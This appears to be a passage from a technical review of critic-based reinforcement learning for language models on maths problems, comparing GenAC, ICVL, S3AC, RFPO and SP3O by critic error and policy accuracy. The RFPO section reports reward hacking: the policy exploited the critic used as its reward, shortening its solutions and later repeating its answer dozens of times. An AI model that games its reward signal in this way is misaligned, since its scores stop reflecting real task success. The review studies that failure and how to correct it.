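The second stage produced most of the improvement. The table shows each model's mean squared error in predicting the success rate of 16 continuations. All the models in the table received the partial solution, the policy's size and its recent average reward as inputs.

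| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5's analyses | 0.137 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 |

The untrained Qwen model did worse than guessing 0.5 every time, which can't give an error above 0.25. GPT-5 did better but was far behind an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's actual results. After this training, the two extra facts about the policy helped the critic only a little, as its error without them was 0.058.

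GenAC's lead over a one-pass critic was larger on problems unlike those in training:

| Test problems | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (same source as training) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

These errors can be compared within a row but not between rows. Both critics have lower errors on AIME than on the training source, probably because the policy fails from most AIME prefixes, so a prediction near 0 is nearly always close. The largest absolute improvement was on MATH500, which differs only mildly from the training problems. The results are evidence of better generalisation, but they do not show that the advantage grows steadily as problems become less familiar.

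The reasoning critic was also better at choosing between candidate next segments. With two candidates, it picked the better one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the one-pass critic. With eight candidates, where chance is 12.5%, the one-pass critic was right 20% of the time and the reasoning critic 33%, so even the reasoning critic would often credit the wrong segment.

GenAC produced only a slightly better policy than the other methods. After 200 batches of 1,024 rollouts, it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, against 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained one-pass critic, and 50.2% for GRPO. Almost 90% of the lead over VC-PPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. Two more VC-PPO runs averaged 51.2% and 50.9%, so GenAC's lead over the best VC-PPO run is 0.7 points. The paper reports only one GenAC run.

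GenAC takes about 2.1 times as much computation per batch as PPO, and nearly four times as much as GRPO. The critic makes a prediction roughly once every 120 policy tokens and generates about 300 tokens each time, so it produces about two and a half times as much text as the policy. Less frequent predictions would reduce the computation but make credit assignment less detailed.

Two design choices may have made the critic seem less useful than it is. Shan and colleagues set λ to 1, so its predictions served only as a baseline. The critic also outputs a whole number from 0 to 10, which is too coarse to reflect a change of a few percentage points in the chance of success. Most steps in the VinePPO experiments caused changes that small.

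### Missing information

In the approach of *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the critic needs better evidence more than it needs extra reasoning. The paper points out that a critic has to infer both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue from a partial solution. Because a critic is only used in training, a developer can give it information that the policy won't have later.

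ICVL gives the critic other rollouts of the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The average of these marks estimates the value before the first step. For later steps, the critic can compare the unfinished solution with attempts that began similarly. If five earlier attempts tried the same substitution and four failed, that is good evidence that a sixth will fail too. The critic still makes each prediction in a single pass, and it uses a language model's existing output layer instead of a new one.

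The examples given to the critic must not include the rollout it is evaluating. Suppose a policy chooses step A 60% of the time and always succeeds after it, and chooses step B 40% of the time and always fails. The value before the choice is 0.6, so A should get an advantage of +0.4 and B an advantage of −0.6. A critic that can look up the rollout's own reward will instead predict 1 before the choice when the rollout takes A, and 0 when it takes B. These predictions are perfect, but they make both advantages 0, so the policy gets no learning signal.

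A baseline may depend on the prefix and on independent rollouts, but not on what the policy did next. GRPO's group average breaks this rule without doing harm because it only partly depends on the rollout's own reward, but a critic that sees this reward can reduce the advantage to zero. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by training a critic on the rollout and its reward. Its training loss fell to zero, and its predictions did not correlate with those of the ICVL critic.

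To test the critics' accuracy, the team sampled eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 rollouts. ICVL lowered the squared error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a rollout, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last. The ordinary critic did worse in the middle third than guessing 0.5 every time, which would give an error of at most 0.25. ICVL's advantage over a well-trained critic might therefore be smaller.

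Adding more rollouts to the critic's input kept reducing its prediction loss, but slowly. The loss was proportional to k^−0.16, where k is the number of rollouts, so doubling k reduces the loss by about 10%, and going from one rollout to 32 reduces it by about 43%.

The effect on the policy was much larger than GenAC's. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 rollouts with each method, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

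| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| PPO, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 55.1 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| PPO with ICVL, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 57.4 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| PPO with ICVL, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 | 86.9 |

ICVL made little difference at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0, the advantages depend entirely on the critic. In that setting, the ordinary critic lost about three quarters of PPO's gain on AIME, while the ICVL critic gave by far the best scores in the table. This is the clearest evidence from any of the four teams that a better critic can produce better credit assignment.

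The 1,024 rollouts that trained the policy are a small part of the data, however. The critic first trained on 32 graded rollouts, each up to 32,000 tokens long, for every problem in DeepScaleR and in the training sets of MATH and GSM8K. The paper doesn't give a total, but Shan and colleagues drew 38,400 training problems from DeepScaleR, and MATH and GSM8K have about 15,000 more. At 32 rollouts per problem, that is roughly 1.7 million rollouts, about 1,700 times as many as trained the policy.

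The 1,024 rollouts were also a selected sample. Each came from a problem whose 32 rollouts included both right and wrong answers, so choosing them required grading at least about 33,000 rollouts. GRPO's 19.0% on AIME doesn't show how well it would do with 1.7 million rollouts. Fine-tuning on the correct rollouts from the whole offline set gave only 13.0%, but that is a weaker method than reinforcement learning.

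Manvi and colleagues used one small model and kept the critic fixed, which is reasonable for a short training run. Over a longer run, the example rollouts would go out of date as the policy changed, and a developer would have to sample new ones. The critic's input is also very long. With 31 examples of 10,000 tokens each, it would have to process 310,000 tokens before the solution it scores.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) tests giving the critic extra information that is easier to obtain, such as a reference answer, a worked solution or a grading rubric. It reports that the benefit depends on the task and that overfitting can cancel it when data are scarce. In the ICVL experiments, the right answer helped the critic less than other rollouts did, presumably because an answer contains no information about how the policy behaves.

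### Too few long, correct solutions

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the data and to how a one-pass critic starts its training. They sampled solutions from a 35-billion-parameter policy before and after reinforcement learning. Of the solutions longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct before training and 61.8% were correct after 1,600 updates. A critic pretrained on the initial policy could therefore learn that very long solutions are almost certainly wrong, and would then undervalue them as the policy produced more correct ones.

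The S3AC method (stabilised, selective and scalable actor-critic) pretrains the critic on rollouts from policies of several strengths, contrary to the usual advice to train a critic only on the current policy. A stronger policy succeeds from prefixes where the initial one would fail, so some of the labels are too high at first. But these rollouts also give the critic examples of the kind of solution that the policy will write later. S3AC keeps updating the critic on fresh rollouts during training, which corrects the early labels.

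The critic pretrained on mixed data had higher explained variance early in training than the one pretrained on rollouts from the initial policy, but the gap later narrowed. After 1,600 updates, the policies trained with these critics averaged 80.8% and 79.9%, respectively, on seven tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data variety, because the mixed set had 327,680 rollouts and 7.1 billion tokens, while the initial-policy set had 65,536 rollouts and 0.7 billion tokens. A larger sample from the initial policy might have closed some of the gap. The mixed data also came from earlier experiments with stronger policies, and a team training its first model of a given kind wouldn't have such data.

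The other problem is the critic's new output layer. It has only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Developers usually scale down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, often 1. With that limit, if the output layer raises the norm to 14, the whole gradient shrinks 14-fold, including the already small gradients for the rest of the network. S3AC starts the output layer with smaller random weights and raises the limit to 10.

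The smaller starting weights reduced the critic's average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45, and its final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Raising the limit reduced the share of updates that were shrunk from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 whether the limit was 1, 10 or removed. The measurements therefore support the smaller starting weights, but not the claim that shrinking the updates had held the critic back.

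The next table compares S3AC with the best critic-free method tested in each setting. Scores are average percentages, and the set of tests varies by policy.

| Policy | Rollouts per problem | Critic-free | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
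| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4 | 80.9 |

At 397 billion parameters, this is by far the largest test of a critic among the four methods. S3AC's biggest lead is at 35 billion parameters with one rollout per problem, where both critic-free methods improved at first and then got worse. In that setting, the critic gives each problem its own baseline, which a batch average can't do. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per update than the critic-free method, a much smaller increase than GenAC's. Shen and colleagues didn't systematically repeat their runs, so the differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

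Part of the gain comes from using the critic to choose problems. Before generating anything, S3AC estimates the policy's chance p of solving a problem from the critic's prediction and any earlier results. It then accepts the problem with probability

m + (1 − m) × 4p(1 − p),

where m is a minimum, usually 0.3. A problem with p = 0.5 always gets in, and one with p = 0.95 gets in 43% of the time. This avoids much of the waste from groups whose rollouts all get the same reward. In a separate comparison on the 35-billion-parameter policy with eight rollouts per problem, it raised S3AC's best score from 79.0% to 80.5%, so it may account for over a third of the 4.1-point lead in the table. The 397-billion-parameter run didn't use it.

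### Large, noisy policy updates

Li, Li and colleagues blame how developers update the policy. PPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, each using only part of the batch. After the first update, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy. The team reviewed 74 of its own training runs and counted a run as a failure if the randomness of the policy's choices fell below about a third of its starting level or rose to nearly twice that level.

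Of the 29 runs with more than one update per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. None of the 25 single-update runs that used 1,024 rollouts per update failed. The runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits and rewards, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Because every run used a critic, we can't tell whether the critic made the policy more sensitive to large updates or whether a critic-free method would have failed as often.

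S3AC made eight updates from each batch and trained stably for 1,600 updates, so stable training doesn't require one update per batch. But its batches on the 35-billion-parameter policy had at least 4,096 rollouts, which gave each update at least 512 to average over. In the largest group of failures that Li, Li and colleagues describe, eight updates shared 256 rollouts, or 32 each. The number of rollouts per update may therefore matter more than the number of updates per batch. S3AC also discards tokens and rollouts whose probabilities have changed too much, so rollouts per update may not be the only reason for the difference in stability.

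### Using the critic as the reward

Li, Li and colleagues trained a critic in this way on 563,200 graded rollouts, over which its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. They then froze the critic and used it to replace the answer checker. They call the method reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), but it still uses a reward, which is the critic's final prediction for a rollout. The critic's earlier predictions serve as the baseline.

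Using the critic's score as the reward, rather than only as a baseline, let the policy exploit the critic's errors. The most damaging error was a length bias. Among rollouts of the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. With the raw score as the reward, the policy's solutions became 73% shorter within 100 updates and its accuracy fell by 17 points.

RFPO corrects the score in two stages, using 512 graded rollouts. It first measures how the score changes with length among correct rollouts and among incorrect ones, averages the two trends and subtracts the result. Separating the two groups preserves the real tendency of long solutions to be wrong more often. For example, if a long, correct solution scores 0.50 and solutions of that length typically score 0.15 less than others with the same outcome, its corrected score is 0.65. RFPO then gives a reward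 of 1 if the corrected score is above 0.52 and 0 otherwise, so the policy gains nothing by raising the score further once it passes 0.52.

The cut-off was essential. One run with the length correction but no cut-off reached 29.2% on AIME 2026, above ordinary PPO's best score of 25.0%. It then fell to 16.2%, below the starting policy, and by then a typical solution stated its answer 68 times.

With both corrections, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests after 300 updates, compared with 41.8% for PPO with an answer checker. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so the experiment had little room to show a difference between the two rewards. The policy also seemed to be starting to exploit the critic. The share of rollouts that earned a reward was at most one percentage point above the true success rate at the start, but about five points above it after 300 updates. The critic still ranked rollouts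 as accurately as before, so only the cut-off was out of date, and it would be easy to measure again.

RFPO saves computation more than labels, because labelling answers takes almost no effort where an answer checker exists. A 300-update run took 281 GPU-hours, compared with 388 for PPO. Preparing the critic took 939 GPU-hours, so it would take about nine such runs to save as much computation as the preparation used, though the preparation also produced the starting policy.

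The more distinctive benefit is that the critic can score unfinished rollouts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the rollouts were incomplete, and RFPO averaged 47.6% over training, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of rollouts finished, and only 21% of those that scored above the cut-off were correct. Training under that limit lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

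S3AC's data suggest that the length bias may come from the critic's training data. If long solutions in that data usually fail, the critic may learn to give any long solution a low score. Pretraining on long, correct rollouts from stronger policies might prevent the bias. Neither team tested this, but a test would only require measuring the length trend in S3AC's two critics.

### Has the one-pass critic reached its limit?

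Shan and colleagues conclude that one-pass critics don't improve with size because they do too little computation. S3AC uses one-pass critics with 35 and 397 billion parameters, and the larger one reached a lower loss in pretraining. The two experiments measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

The critics in the GenAC experiment trained on at most about 205,000 rollouts, or 0.2 billion tokens, all from one policy. S3AC's largest critic trained on 1.85 million rollouts and 10 billion tokens, about 50 times as many tokens. If the amount of data or the noise in 0-or-1 rewards limited the GenAC critics, they would all have made similar errors whatever their size. The large differences between runs of the same size also suggest that some critics trained badly, because if one-pass critics can't represent the values, they should fail in every run.

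S3AC's evidence also has gaps. Its two critics predicted the results of different policies on different data, and a policy that nearly always succeeds is easier to predict, so the larger critic could have had a lower loss without being any better. Shen and colleagues didn't compare their critics with one that reasons, or measure errors against repeated continuations at both sizes. S3AC also doesn't rely heavily on its critic, because its setting of λ gives the final reward a weight of about 51% at the first token, compared with practically zero in VAPO. Good results from the policy are therefore weak evidence that the critic judges individual steps well.

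Experiments by Li, Yan and colleagues show that a one-pass critic can improve a good deal without any extra computation. They found that a PPO critic's predictions barely change over the course of a rollout, even where the policy's real chance of success jumps. The usual loss compares the prediction at every token with the same final reward. For predictions v1, …, vT with average m, that loss can be written as

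average of (vt − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (vt − m)².

The second term penalises any variation within the rollout. For instance, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 with a reward of 1 give a loss of 0.34, while two predictions of 0.5 give 0.25. The true values still minimise the loss averaged over all rollouts, so the penalty can flatten predictions only when data or training time is limited. The paper's other explanation is that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates, which add little information.

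The proposed repair, SP3O, applies the loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a rollout, with a fourth near the end of long rollouts. This raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average on seven mathematics tests from 37.6% to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 48.5% to 50.5%. Three randomly placed points gave the smaller policy only 36.6%, so the spacing of the points mattered, not just the reduction in their number.

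SP3O also reduced the critic's error in tracking changes within a rollout by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. GenAC reduced error by 20% on familiar problems. The two measures differ, but changing the loss may reduce error on such problems as much as having the critic write 300 tokens for each prediction.

ICVL supports a similar conclusion. Its critic also predicts in one pass, and better information cut its errors by more than half. This doesn't rule out a need for more computation, because computation and information can substitute for each other. A critic that reasons at length may work out the right answer for itself, while a one-pass critic has to get that information from its input.

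One experiment could separate these explanations. A team would freeze a single policy and train one-pass and reasoning critics of several sizes on the same rollouts, first 200,000 and then 2 million. The one-pass critics should use S3AC's starting weights and SP3O's loss to avoid known faults. The team would then check each critic's predictions against at least 128 continuations per prefix and test how well it ranks attempts at the same problem. If computation is the limit, the one-pass critics' errors should level off well above those of the reasoning critics, however much data they get. If their errors keep falling with more data, the plateau that Shan and colleagues found came from the training, not the architecture.

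A less demanding test would train a one-pass critic to copy the averaged predictions of a reasoning critic, which are much less noisy than single rewards. If the copy did equally well on new problems, a single pass would be enough to represent the values. Manvi and colleagues similarly trained critics to copy ICVL's predictions without access to the other rollouts. The copies' predictions correlated with ICVL's at 0.57, or 0.70 when the critic was also given the right answer. Cleaner labels therefore didn't make up for the missing rollouts. Repeating that test with a critic that reasons would show how much of the missing information reasoning can recover.
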